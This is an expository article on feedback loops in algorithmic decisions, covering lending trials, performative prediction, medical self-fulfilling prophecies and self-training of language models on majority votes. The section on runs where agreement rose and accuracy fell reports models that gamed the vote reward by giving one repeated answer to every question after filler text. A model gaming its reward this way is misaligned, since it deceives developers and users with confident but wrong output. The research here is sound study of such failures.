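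A trial should also be easy to reverse. A lender can offer a small credit line and raise it later, and a clinic can begin with a treatment whose effects wear off quickly. Such trials give less complete information, since someone who repays $300 over three months may not manage $10,000 over five years. Sometimes a cheaper test can come first. *Making the Cut* (Schumann, Lang and colleagues, 2019) treats hiring as a sequence in which every applicant gets a cheap check, such as a résumé review, and only some go on to a costly interview. In simulations with data from a large US graduate programme, the paper's methods selected better candidates or spent less than the existing process.

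Experts can remove the most dangerous cases from a test before the random draw, and they can choose cases where the model looks wrong. In a lending field experiment described in *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (ASU News, 2026), some loan evaluators could see the main factors behind the algorithm's score. They didn't disagree with the algorithm much more often than other evaluators did, but their overrides were more selective and more effective. Expert choice can't replace random choice, though, because if an expert approves only the refused applicants who seem most reliable, the lender learns little about the others from their repayments.

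### Finding outcomes without an experiment

The system can still observe the outcomes of some options it rejects. *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* (2026) follows cryptocurrency tokens that a trading program decided not to buy. Their market prices remain available, so the program can record what happened next at no risk. This evidence is imperfect because buying a token might have changed its price.

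A refused borrower may get a loan elsewhere, and a credit bureau may record whether they repay it. But the other lender's terms may differ, and it also selects which applicants to accept. A bureau's score is weaker evidence than a repayment record because it is another prediction. When Kozodoi and colleagues used bureau scores to label Monedo's refused applicants, the resulting model did slightly worse than one that ignored those applicants.

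Differences between human decision-makers can also supply missing outcomes. Lakkaraju and colleagues propose a method called contraction. Suppose one judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a stricter judge releases 80. An analyst has a model pick the ten riskiest of the lenient judge's 90 to detain, then counts how many of the remaining 80 failed to return to court. The analyst can compare this number with the same count for the strict judge's 80. The comparison is fair if the two judges receive similar cases, for instance because the court assigns them at random. The analyst still cannot learn what the ten defendants whom the lenient judge detained would have done if released.

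Li and colleagues were able to use a similar idea in hiring because the company randomly assigned applicants to recruiters who differed in strictness. An organisation with several independent decision-makers may therefore already have some of the evidence it needs. If it replaces them all with one model, it loses this source of evidence and will have to vary decisions deliberately.

### Testing people who did not volunteer

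Refusing applicants also harms people, but this harm is harder to see than the 12 extra defaults because no one records it. If 15% of the 4,000 refused applicants would have defaulted, the other 3,400 would have repaid. A policy of never testing refusals leaves those 3,400 without loans and exposes later applicants to the same mistake.

An older experiment, run by people rather than an AI system, provides evidence that such loans can help borrowers. In *Expanding Credit Access*, Karlan and Zinman (2010) worked with a South African lender that charged about 200% interest a year. The lender encouraged its loan officers to approve a random selection of the applicants it had narrowly refused. The sample consisted of 787 people. Loan officers had first excluded anyone they considered egregiously uncreditworthy, according to Innovations for Poverty Action, a research organisation that evaluates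 anti-poverty programmes.

The loans produced significant net benefits for borrowers across a wide range of outcomes. A summary by J-PAL, another research network in the field, adds that perceived stress rose, while symptoms of depression fell among men. The loans were profitable, though much less so than loans to more creditworthy applicants. These results support testing people near the threshold but not lending to everyone the lender refused, which Monedo's 66% suggests would be risky.

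The main objection is that the people who bear the risk may not be the ones who benefit. A borrower who defaults in the test may lose access to credit for years, while the lender and future applicants gain the information. Borrowers who agree to a loan have also not necessarily agreed to take part in an experiment, and they may take the approval as a sign that the lender thinks they can afford the loan, when it came from a random draw. The lender can meet part of this objection by explaining the test, waiving late fees and not reporting test defaults to credit bureaus. A lender that is unwilling to pay for these protections leaves borrowers to bear the losses from its data collection.

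Optimistic rules make this more pressing because they direct tests to the people the system has the least data on. In the hiring study, that meant more interviews for groups the company had overlooked. With a risky drug, it could mean more injuries among patients whom earlier trials had neglected. The fairness of testing these groups more depends on whether the test gives people something they want or exposes them to danger.

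Medicine has a long-running dispute about how a trial should change as results arrive. The statistician Donald Berry writes in *Adaptive Bayesian Clinical Trials* that it seemed unethical to him to keep assigning patients at random to therapies that were doing poorly. He also criticises trial organisers for avoiding the dilemma by not looking at the outcomes. Thompson sampling would assign more patients to the treatment that is doing better, but early results can mislead. If one treatment works in 30% of patients and another in 45%, the worse one will be ahead after ten patients on each about 17% of the time. A trial that shifts too quickly may therefore give more patients the worse treatment and take longer to establish which one future patients should get.

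Consent is hardest to obtain when a decision affects a whole area. A police department could send some patrols to randomly chosen neighbourhoods to check its crime predictions, but residents couldn't opt out of the extra stops. A survey asking residents whether they have been victims of crime would provide evidence from the same neighbourhoods, and each person could decline to answer.

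## Retraining when predictions change outcomes

A lender that approves at random some applicants it would otherwise refuse learns how they repay at the price it charged them. If the lender bases that price on a predicted risk of default, the prediction can help cause the default, as in the outcome loop described earlier. Retraining on the lender's records can then make things worse even if the records are complete and correctly weighted.

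Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative when it influences the outcome it aims to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also titled *Performative Prediction*, trace the problem to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that a published economic forecast changes what people do and so invalidates itself. Anyone who repeatedly retrains a model on outcomes it has influenced needs to know whether the model eventually stabilizes and, if it does, whether the result is acceptable.

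### A prediction that makes itself true

Suppose 10% of a lender's borrowers default when the price ignores risk. Each percentage point of predicted risk raises the price enough to add 0.6 of a point, so the default rate is

0.10 + 0.6 × (predicted rate).

The first model learns from loans made before the lender priced by risk, so it predicts a 10% default rate. The lender raises its prices based on that prediction, and 16% of borrowers default. After retraining, the model predicts 16%, and the next default rate is 19.6%. The rate keeps rising in smaller steps towards 25%, the level at which the prediction matches the outcome, since 0.10 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.25.

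An auditor who compared predicted with observed defaults would now find no error, but defaults have risen to two and a half times their earlier level, and the pricing causes 15 of every 25.

Acting on a prediction can also prevent the predicted outcome. Suppose 30% of a school's pupils would drop out without help, and each percentage point of predicted risk leads the school to provide enough help to lower that rate by half a point. Successive models predict 30%, 15%, 22.5% and 18.75%, and the sequence settles at 20%. The early predictions alternate between too high and too low, but fewer pupils drop out than without the system.

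Raising interest rates can increase a lender's default rate without making any borrower less able to repay. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) simulates a lender whose rates drive away safer customers because they are more sensitive to cost. Borrowers with a given risk score default as often as before, but a larger share of the remaining borrowers have high risk scores. To reverse this, the lender would have to win back the customers who left, as easier terms for those who stayed wouldn't be enough.

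### The condition for settling

Perdomo and colleagues describe the general case with a distribution map, D(θ). Here θ stands for a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and D(θ) is the distribution of features and outcomes that appears once that model is in use. Ordinary machine learning assumes that this distribution is the same for every model. Retraining, which they call repeated risk minimisation, chooses

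θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises the average loss ℓ(z; θ) on data z from D(θₜ).

The loss ℓ measures how wrong the model is on a record z. A stable point is a model that this step returns unchanged, such as the prediction of 25%. Whether retraining reaches one depends on three constants:

- ε, the sensitivity, limits how far the data move when the model changes. A change of one unit in θ moves the distribution by at most ε, measured by the least shifting needed to turn one distribution into the other.
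- β, the smoothness, limits how hard a change in the data pulls on the model. A change of one unit in a record alters the slope of the loss by at most β.
- γ, the strong convexity, says how firmly the loss holds the model in place. The slope rises by at least γ for each unit that the model moves away from its best value.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that if ε < γ/β, retraining converges to a single stable point from any starting model. If two models' parameters differ by one unit, their data differ by at most ε, which changes the slope of the loss by at most εβ. Since the slope rises by at least γ per unit of parameter change, the two retrained models are at most εβ/γ apart. When ε < γ/β, this bound is below 1, so each retraining brings the models closer together and they converge to the same point.

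In the loan example with squared error, β and γ are both 2 and ε is 0.6, so the distance from the stable point shrinks to 60% of its previous size each round. It falls from 15 percentage points to 9, then to 5.4, and is less than 0.1 after ten rounds.

The theorem can fail if any of its assumptions is dropped. Perdomo and colleagues give an example with a linear loss, which has no curvature to keep the model stable. Retraining then makes the model jump between −1 and 1 forever, however weakly the model affects the data.

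### Exact predictions and good ones

In this theory, an optimal point is the model with the lowest loss on the data that its own use produces. It can differ from the stable point. In the loan example, the average squared error at the stable prediction of 25% is 0.1875. If the lender always predicted 0%, only 10% of borrowers would default and the error would be 0.10. Predicting 0% is optimal here, even though it underestimates the default rate by ten percentage points, because it keeps prices low, which makes defaults rarer and easier to predict.

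Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal points lie close together when the model's influence is weak. With an influence of 0.6, their bound guarantees only that the two predictions differ by at most 60 percentage points.

Predictions can also become more accurate in ways that harm people. In a version of an example from Perdomo and colleagues, one group has a 70% chance of some outcome and another has a 30% chance, and predictions push both groups further from 50%. The stable predictions are 75% and 25%, which exactly match the rates they produce. Predictions of 83% and 17% push the real rates to about 77% and 23%, and the average error falls slightly because outcomes are easier to predict when their rates are further from 50%. If the outcome is default, the lender has reduced its error by making the riskier group default more often. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering,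 in contrast to learning. A lender should therefore judge a pricing model by how many borrowers default under it, as well as by its error.

Stability is easy to check. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner suggest collecting data under the current model, training a new model on those data, and seeing whether it fits them better than the current one. If it doesn't, the current model is stable. They compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data never contradict the model. No similar check exists for optimality, because data collected under one model generally don't show what would happen under another.

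### Loops that remember a bad start

Early mistakes have no lasting effect in the loan-price loop, although the pricing itself does lasting harm. If the first model had wrongly predicted 60%, the next default rates would have been 46% and 37.6%, and the sequence would still have ended at 25%.

A threshold can make an initial error permanent. Suppose borrowers default 10% of the time at the normal price and 50% of the time at a penalty price, which the lender charges when predicted risk is 30% or more. Predictions of 10% and 50% are then both stable, because each leads the lender to charge the price that produces the predicted default rate.

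The lender first judges each group on ten normally priced loans. By chance, 7% of groups will have three or more defaults and get the penalty price. Half of their borrowers then default, which appears to confirm the judgement. The chance that fewer than 30 of the next 100 borrowers default is below one in 10,000, so further data will almost never return the group to the normal price. With 100 identical groups, the lender would trap about seven, and the penalty price would cause 400 extra defaults per 1,000 borrowers in each. If the lender had judged each group on 100 normally priced loans, the risk of a trap would have been less than one in ten million.

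Unlike the clinic, which had no new data on the better treatment it abandoned, this lender has plenty of data on the trapped group, but only at the penalty price. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), another survey, suggests making each prediction conditional on the interest rate. Such a model could learn that the penalty causes defaults, but its only data on the trapped group at the normal price would be the ten misleading loans. The lender would need to offer some of the group's borrowers the normal price again.

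Raising the price gradually doesn't necessarily remove the trap. Suppose the default rate rises evenly from 10% at a predicted risk of 20% to 50% at a predicted risk of 40%. With repeated retraining, a group first judged at 29% moves through 28%, 26%, 22% and 14% to 10%, while a group first judged at 31% moves through 32%, 34%, 38% and 46% to 50%. Each point of predicted risk in this range adds two points of default, so ε is 2 and each retraining doubles small differences in predicted risk. If the same rise were spread over more than 40 points of predicted risk, ε would be below 1 and only one stable point would remain.

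Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount that in the 1950s Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon showed that if the outcome changes continuously with the prediction, at least one possible prediction would come true if published. The result doesn't establish how many such predictions exist or whether retraining finds them. In the gradual example, 30% is also a stable point, but retraining moves away from it after even the smallest error.

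Stable points can favour different groups. Microsoft Research illustrates this in a summary of *The Disparate Equilibria of Algorithmic Decision Making when Individuals Invest Rationally* (2020). A university admits students by test score, and qualified students score above 1200 in one group and above 1500 in another. An initial threshold of 1400 shuts out some qualified students in the first group, so fewer people in it think studying is worthwhile. The university then sees fewer qualified applicants with scores between 1200 and 1500 and raises the threshold to 1500, which discourages the first group further.

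In the underlying model, subsidising the cost of becoming qualified raised the disadvantaged group's qualification rate in the long run. Using a separate rule for each group was less reliable. When no rule could identify qualified people without error, separate rules could keep a group's qualification rate at its low starting level, even where a joint rule would have raised it.

### Where the convergence theorems fail

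Thresholds can also leave a loop with no stable point. Suppose a school helps all pupils in a group when their predicted dropout risk is 30% or more, and this help cuts the real risk from 40% to 10%. A model trained on pupils who got no help predicts 40%, so the school helps them and 10% drop out. The next model predicts 10%, so the school stops helping and 40% drop out. Perdomo and colleagues give an abstract version of this example, in which retraining alternates between two answers forever.

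*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) shows that choosing at random among several models restores stability, however abruptly people respond. The models can come from any training method whose average loss approaches that of the best single model in hindsight. For squared error, one such method is retraining on all past data instead of only the latest round. In the school example, the school would then offer help in about one round out of three, and dropout would average 30%, in line with the average prediction. This is stable in the paper's sense, but the school could keep dropout at 10% by helping everyone in every round.

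Without this randomisation, a stable model may be impractical to find even if one exists. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that finding one is computationally hard in the worst case once the model's influence passes the threshold for convergence.

The basic theory also assumes that the same model always produces the same data. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2022), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, drop this assumption because people's finances depend on their past and some groups take longer than others to react to a new model. Suppose the default rate is 0.10 plus 0.6 times the predicted rate plus 0.6 times the previous default rate. The price effect is no stronger than before, but the two effects add up to more than 1, so the rate rises from 10% to 22%, 36%, 54%, 74% and 99% over five rounds of retraining.

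Brown and colleagues also study delayed retraining, in which the operator waits for the population to settle under one model before training the next. This can reduce the number of retrainings, but it wouldn't help the lender here. Under a fixed model, defaults would settle at 25% plus 1.5 times the predicted rate, so each new prediction would still be higher than the last.

A calculation that is correct for one lender alone can be wrong when other decision-makers also influence the outcome. *Multi-agent Performative Prediction* (Piliouras and Yu, 2022) studies several decision-makers that predict the same outcome and all influence it. Their models settle under some conditions but can become unstable, and even chaotic, when they update too quickly. A lender whose borrowers also owe money elsewhere should therefore not rely only on its own feedback strength to judge whether its model will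 settle.

### What retraining favours

In *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, Hardt (2026) examines what happens when a model strongly influences the outcome it predicts. Hardt assumes that part of the outcome, the stable signal, doesn't depend on the model. If the stable signal is s and each unit of prediction adds b units to the outcome, the stable point is s/(1 − b). For the lender, this gives 0.10/(1 − 0.6) = 0.25.

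Two retrainings are enough to estimate b. The lender's predictions rose by 6 points in the first retraining and by 3.6 in the second, so the estimate is 3.6/6, or 0.6. The lender could use this to calculate the 25% in advance and change its pricing before defaults reached that level. But with 1,000 loans per round, chance gives the estimate a 95% margin of error of nearly ±0.6, which is too wide to show whether the loop settles. With 100,000 loans, the margin is about ±0.06. The method also fails if the economy changes between rounds, because the lender can't separate the effect of that change from its own influence.

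When b is greater than 1, plain retraining makes predictions grow without limit. Hardt shows that regularisation, a penalty on large predictions, can stop this growth. Suppose a video site predicts watch time and displays videos with higher predictions more prominently. Based on quality alone, people would watch one video for two minutes and another for one minute, and each predicted minute adds 1.2 minutes of real watch time. With a penalty that halves every new prediction, the predictions settle at 2.5 and 1.25 minutes. The real watch times are five and 2.5 minutes, so the predictions are far too low, but they still rank the videos by quality.

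Hardt argues on this basis that even if a click depends 90% on the site's ranking and only 10% on quality, retraining eventually settles on quality, though it may take a while. If the site rescales its predictions to a fixed size after each round, Hardt's bound on their deviation from the signal shrinks by 10% a round, so a tenfold reduction can take 22 rounds. Hardt also finds similar behaviour in language models trained on generated text, which the next section covers.

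A correct ranking does little to help borrowers, because what they pay depends on the predicted number. The ranking can also be wrong when people respond differently to the model, as Hardt acknowledges. Suppose one group has a baseline default rate of 12% and a feedback strength of 0.2, while another has a baseline of 10% and a strength of 0.6. Their stable rates are 15% and 25%, so retraining makes the safer group look much riskier. This could easily happen if the second group has less money to spare when prices rise.

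### Accurate models that harm patients

Doctors sometimes reserve a scarce or burdensome treatment for patients who are likely to do well. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to reduce radiotherapy in end-stage cancer. The hospital builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth, and stops giving radiotherapy to patients with fast-growing tumours, who have the worst prospects. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withdraws the treatment from the patients who benefit most.

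The usual test misses this harm, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose there are two equal-sized groups of patients. Radiotherapy makes no difference to those with slow-growing tumours, 60% of whom survive, but raises survival from 20% to 40% among those with fast-growing ones. A common measure of accuracy, the AUC, measures how well a model ranks survivors above non-survivors, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. When everyone received radiotherapy, the model's AUC was 0.60. After the change, patients with fast-growing tumours no longer receive it and their survival falls to 20%, yet the AUC rises to 0.71 because survival now differs more between the two groups.

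A model's measured accuracy can fall because the model works well. Suppose two groups of equal size have heart attack risks of 10% and 30%, and the model leads doctors to give the second group a new drug that halves their risk. The AUC falls from 0.66 to 0.56, and a hospital that looked only at accuracy might withdraw a useful model.

van Amsterdam and colleagues work out what a change in AUC means in each situation:

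| Treatment before the model | Treatment with the model | AUC rises | AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Only patients with a good predicted outcome | Harm | Benefit |
| No one | Only patients with a good predicted outcome | Benefit | Harm |
| Everyone | Only high-risk patients | Benefit | Harm |
| No one | Only high-risk patients | Harm | Benefit |

The table assumes that the model divides patients into two groups, that the mix of patients stays the same, and that doctors previously treated either all patients or none. Real hospitals rarely meet these conditions exactly. Van Amsterdam and colleagues offer the table for judging past deployments and don't recommend it for testing new models. In their simulations, harmful cases occurred without extreme treatment effects, including some in which the AUC rose by more than 0.1.

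In the radiotherapy example, checking calibration (the match between predicted and observed rates) would reveal a change, since the model predicts 40% survival for a group in which 20% now survive. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a model that is well calibrated both before and after deployment has made no difference to outcomes, because it either changed no treatment decisions or changed them only for patients on whom the treatment has no effect.

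The analysis covers a single deployment, and retraining would remove even this warning. The retrained radiotherapy model would predict 20%, which would match the outcomes exactly. A hospital should therefore keep the original model and its predictions so that it can still compare them with later outcomes.

*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical case. A hospital offers ECMO, a machine that oxygenates blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10% predicted chance of survival. The model predicts a 9% chance for a patient with severe lung failure who has had a stem-cell transplant. The hospital withholds ECMO from such patients, they die, and the retrained model predicts 0%. If ECMO later improves enough to save some of them, the hospital's records won't show it.

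*The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* points out that a prediction can block learning even when it doesn't change the outcome. If doctors withdraw treatment from a patient who would have died anyway, no one can tell from the death whether they were right. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight in training to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced, and looking for patients whom doctors treated despite a poor prediction. Reducing the weight of some outcomes leaves less data to learn from, and looking for treated patients can help only if such patients exist. Doctors may also have treated them because they looked healthier than the model's inputs suggested.

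Balcarcel and colleagues favour models that predict a patient's outcome under each possible treatment. For the transplant patient, such a model would estimate survival with and without ECMO, and doctors could offer ECMO where the difference was large. These models need either data from randomised trials or strong assumptions about why past patients received their treatments. Balcarcel and colleagues also recommend recording how often clinicians follow a model's advice. If clinicians usually follow it and the predicted events become rare, a fall in the model's accuracy may be a sign of success.

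### Measuring the effect in use

Most of these results come from theory, simulation or hypothetical cases, and there is less evidence from deployed systems. Some of that evidence shows that acting on a prediction can prevent the predicted outcome. Jabri found that police visits to predicted areas reduced serious crime. *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023) cites experimental evidence that school early-warning systems can reduce chronic absence and course failure.

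Farina and Perdomo cite a study of Wisconsin public schools in which the chance of graduating jumped at the cutoff below which a warning system marked pupils as at risk. This jump violates the earlier convergence theorems' assumption of a smooth response. Its cause is hard to determine. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), the state ran the system from 2012 to 2023 without telling schools how to act on the scores, and it collected no systematic data on what they did.

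For medical models, van Amsterdam and colleagues think the best evidence comes from a trial that gives randomly selected clinicians access to the predictions and compares their patients' outcomes with those of patients whose clinicians have no access. Comparing the same hospital before and after deployment is easier but can confuse the model's effect with other changes.

An operator can also test whether predictions affect outcomes before deploying a model. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) proposes assigning predictions to cases at random and checking whether the outcomes differ. Giving doctors random predictions about seriously ill patients would be dangerous, but a lender could vary its prices within their normal range. In the loan example, the lender could price half of the test loans as if predicted risk were 0% and half as if it were 10%. With about 490 loans at each price, it would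 have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between default rates of 10% and 16%. Dividing that six-point difference by the ten-point difference in predicted risk gives the feedback strength of 0.6, though with so few loans the margin of error is about 0.4 either way.

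## Training language models on their own answers

A developer who trains a language model on the model's own answers may get no feedback on whether they were correct, whereas a lender that retrains on its own loans sees which borrowers repay. Each answer becomes a pseudo-label, which training treats as correct whether or not it is. Developers accept this because true answers are expensive to collect, and for the hardest problems nobody has them.

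Training a language model on its own answers often works, but it can also make the model more certain of its mistakes. Results from 2025 and 2026 show both outcomes. Which one occurs seems to depend largely on whether mistakes on different questions push the model in the same direction.

### How majority-vote training works

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained a mathematics model by repeating four steps:

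1. Take a batch of questions and sample several responses to each from the current model. They used 16 questions and 32 responses.
2. Compare the final answers and take the commonest one as the pseudo-label.
3. Give each response a reward of 1 if its final answer matches the pseudo-label, and 0 if it doesn't.
4. Adjust the model so that rewarded responses become more likely, then start again with the adjusted model.

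Suppose five responses to one question end in 12, 12, 12, 15 and 15. Each 12 gets a reward of 1 and each 15 gets 0, so the average is 0.6. Training subtracts that average from each reward, so each 12 counts as +0.4 and each 15 as −0.6. The update makes 12 more likely even if the right answer is 15. If all five responses had ended in 12, every difference would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the question.

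This is the reweighting by mere choice described in the first section, since the model gets no new information about the question. It can still help, because a vote is often more accurate than a single response. If a model is right 60% of the time and there are two possible answers, a majority of 31 responses is right about 87% of the time. The goal of training is to make a single response as accurate as the vote.

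### The threshold at one half

The same vote works against a model that is usually wrong. With two possible answers and a probability p of being right, a majority of three is right with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p).

If a model's single answers are right 40% of the time, a majority vote of three is therefore right only 35.2% of the time, and a majority vote of five only 31.7%. Suppose the developer retrains the model each round until its single answers are exactly as accurate as its majority vote of three was before that round.

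| Round | Start at 45% | Start at 55% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42.5% | 57.5% |
| 2 | 38.9% | 61.1% |
| 3 | 33.6% | 66.4% |
| 4 | 26.3% | 73.7% |
| 5 | 17.1% | 82.9% |
| 6 | 7.7% | 92.3% |

Training a model on the majority vote of its own answers creates an amplifying loop. Accuracies of 0% and 100% are stable, but retraining pushes accuracy further from 50% after even a small deviation. With three sampled responses, each round multiplies a small deviation by 1.5. Sampling more responses increases this factor, to about 4.5 with 31.

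When a question has more than two possible answers, the right answer has to appear more often than any single wrong one for the pseudo-label to be correct. A model that gives the right answer 30% of the time will usually produce a correct pseudo-label if the rest of its answers are spread over many different wrong ones, but a model that is right 40% of the time usually won't if it gives the same wrong answer 45% of the time.

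The calculation assumes that training on one question does not affect the answers to any other. This is false for a language model, because all its answers depend on the same parameters.

### Runs in which agreement rose and accuracy fell

Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model from Alibaba, on three sets of mathematics problems and tested it on competition questions it had not trained on. On two of the sets, majority-vote training did about as well as training on true answers. On the third and hardest, DAPO, which has 17,398 problems, accuracy with majority-vote training rose just as quickly at first, peaked after roughly 400 to 600 steps and then fell sharply. Training on true answers kept improving the model beyond that point.

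The reward jumped just as accuracy fell, because the model had begun to produce nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every question. Shafayat and colleagues point out that the reward encourages this. If 40% of a model's responses to a hard question give the most common answer, only those 40% earn a reward, while a model that always gives the same answer earns full reward on every question.

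The effect of majority-vote training varies between models. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, tested it on models from two families, using tasks that included mathematics and science questions. Only models with extra mathematical pretraining improved. One general-purpose model improved on science questions at first but collapsed after 500 steps, as its responses converged on a single output. Rewarding a model for its own confidence, without any vote, led to collapse in every setting.

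Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate two reasons why a pseudo-label can be wrong. The model's commonest answer may be wrong however many responses the developer samples, which they call population-majority bias. Or the commonest answer may be right, but a limited sample happens to favour another one. For two possible answers, they write the chance of a wrong pseudo-label as

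U = B + (1 − 2B)V.

Here B is 1 if the long-run majority is wrong and 0 if it is right, and V is the chance that the sampled majority differs from the long-run one. For the model that is right 40% of the time, B is 1. With three responses, V is 35.2%, so the pseudo-label is wrong 64.8% of the time. With 31 responses, it is wrong about 87% of the time. When the long-run majority is wrong, the pseudo-label can be right only by chance, and more samples make that less likely. Agreement among the responses doesn't reveal the error, because a model can give the same wrong answer every time.

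In one extreme case, they trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on the 30 questions of AIME25, the 2025 edition of a US mathematics competition. Before training, 0.8% of its answers were right. During training, the average share of responses that agreed with the vote rose towards 100%, but the pseudo-labels stayed almost entirely wrong and accuracy fell to zero. Accuracy had little room to fall, but anyone who used agreement to judge reliability would have seen a nearly perfect score.

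The same model's accuracy fell much more on 1,351 mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of professional knowledge. Standard majority-vote training cut it from 39.5% to 10.9%, while a larger model from the same series improved from 72.4% to 76.1%. Wang and colleagues report accuracy at the end of a fixed training period. This is stricter than reporting each run's highest accuracy, which a developer without the true answers couldn't identify.

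### Why training can survive many wrong labels

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) found in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* that majority-vote training sometimes teaches a model to answer questions on which its long-run majority was wrong. This could not happen if training on one question had no effect on the others. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base for 20 steps on majority votes and tested it on 134 hard problems outside the training set. Before training, the model's majority answer was wrong on 66 of these. After training, it was right on 13 of the 66, or 20%, whereas resampling alone changed about 7% of wrong majorities to right ones. Of the 68 problems with a right majority before training, three became wrong.

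The explanation offered starts with how training changes the model's parameters. Each question contributes a gradient, which is a list of small proposed changes, and the update is the sum of these lists over the whole batch. In batches of 64 or more questions, a question's own gradient accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's response to it, so a wrong label has little effect on the response to its own question. In the first batch, 76 questions had a wrong majority answer but at least one correct response. The full update still made correct responses more likely on 82% of these questions, according to a first-order estimate.

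The effect of wrong labels depends on whether their errors add up. If each wrong label pushes the parameters in an unrelated direction, the pushes partly cancel, and their sum grows only with the square root of the number of errors. The useful part of the update points in a shared direction, so in large batches it grows in proportion to the number of questions. Wilson and colleagues use the term "coherence" for the degree to which errors point the same way. They measure it as the average alignment between pairs of questions, where 0 means unrelated directions and 1 means identical ones.

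They derive how far the errors turn the update away from the one that true labels would give. If a share ε of the B questions has a wrong label, and wrong labels push as hard as right ones, the sideways error relative to the useful update is

R = √( ε · (1 + (εB − 1)ρₑ) / (1 + (B − 1)ρ) ),

where ρₑ is the coherence of the errors and ρ that of the correct gradients. The table below uses this formula with 30% wrong labels and ρ = 0.02, close to a value they measured. It gives the angle between the two updates, assuming that the errors leave the useful part at full strength.

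| Questions per batch | Unrelated errors (ρₑ = 0) | Shared errors (ρₑ = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 26° | 29° |
| 256 | 13° | 33° |
| 4,096 | 3° | 34° |

Larger batches almost eliminate the first kind of error and do nothing about the second.

To test this on real models, Wilson and colleagues scored the same responses once with majority votes and once with true answers, then compared the directions of the two updates. They measured similarity by the cosine, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated directions and −1 for opposite ones. Updates from different questions never match perfectly, even when both use true answers, so they corrected for this. For one model, the cosine between an update from votes on half the questions and an update from true answers on the other half was 0.834. It was 0.842 when both halves used true answers and 0.831 when both used votes. The corrected value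 is 0.834/√(0.842 × 0.831), or about 1.00. For the other four models, the corrected value was also 1 within the margin of error.

They then corrupted the true rewards for Qwen3-1.7B-Base's responses in two ways. In the first, they flipped the rewards of randomly chosen responses. In the second, they flipped about the same share but used one rule for every question, choosing the longest correct responses and the shortest incorrect ones.

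| Share of rewards flipped | Random flips | Flips by length |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

Random flips weakened the update but didn't change its direction. At a flip rate of 30%, a correct response earns 0.7 on average and an incorrect one 0.3, so the gap between them shrinks to 40% of its original size. The shared rule taught the model to prefer short responses, and at 30% the update pointed slightly away from the correct update. The value of 1.04 has no margin of error because the updates at that flip rate were too noisy to calculate one.

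The random-flip test flips the rewards of individual responses, while a wrong majority rewards a whole group of matching wrong answers, so the test doesn't show that models in general can tolerate 30% wrong votes. The more relevant result is that the errors of real majority votes were no more coherent than the updates from a random reward. This was still true after 20 steps, when only about 35% of the pseudo-labels were correct.

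Wilson and colleagues are cautious about generalising from these results. Their training runs used one model and lasted 26 steps, and they did not analyse a sharp rise in the randomness of its responses after step 15. Qwen models can also improve with rewards unrelated to correctness. Over the nine steps they compared, the errors built up slightly faster than unrelated errors would. Training with true answers also still produced a better model than majority-vote training. On a standard set of 500 problems, it raised the accuracy of a 64-response vote from 74.7% to 84.5%, while majority-vote training raised it to 77.2%.

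### What separates the two sets of results

The two groups of experiments differ in several ways that the idea of coherence helps to explain, most obviously in length. Wilson and colleagues studied a model's first 20 training steps, while the collapses on DAPO and on science questions came after 400 or more. The early part of Shafayat's curve, where training on votes works as well as training on true answers, is consistent with Wilson's result.

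Batch size may also matter. Wilson and colleagues, who used batches of 256 questions, estimate that the shared, useful part of the update outweighs the part specific to individual questions once a batch exceeds roughly 40 to 70 questions. Shafayat and colleagues used batches of 16, which would leave more unrelated error in each update, though the threshold may differ for their model.

The AIME25 run repeated the same 30 questions for 240 passes. A wrong majority answer to a question pushed the model in much the same direction each time, so errors that were unrelated within a batch could still add up over time. Wilson and colleagues say they expect their result to fail when questions are repeated. The run also started from low accuracy. The two models that began below 1% on AIME25 collapsed under every method that Wang and colleagues tried, but the three that began between 2% and 8% improved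 under standard majority voting, one of them from 6.1% to 17.4%. Accuracy below 50% is therefore not enough to predict collapse.

The final stage of training on DAPO is the clearest case of a shared error. Giving the same answer to every question raises the reward on all of them, so training on each question moves the model in the same direction. No one has measured the coherence of errors during such a collapse, but a developer can easily check for a collapse by counting how often the same final answer is chosen for unrelated questions.

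Rahman and colleagues replaced some of the true answers in the training data with the model's own most common wrong answer to each question. In most settings, replacing up to 30% had little effect on test accuracy, and Qwen models on mathematics and science kept their gains with up to 70% replaced. These errors were specific to each question, as in Wilson's account. Llama models, from Meta, got worse once half the labels were wrong, and earned almost as much training reward from corrupted labels as from clean ones. Rahman and colleagues take this as a sign that the Llama models memorised answers.

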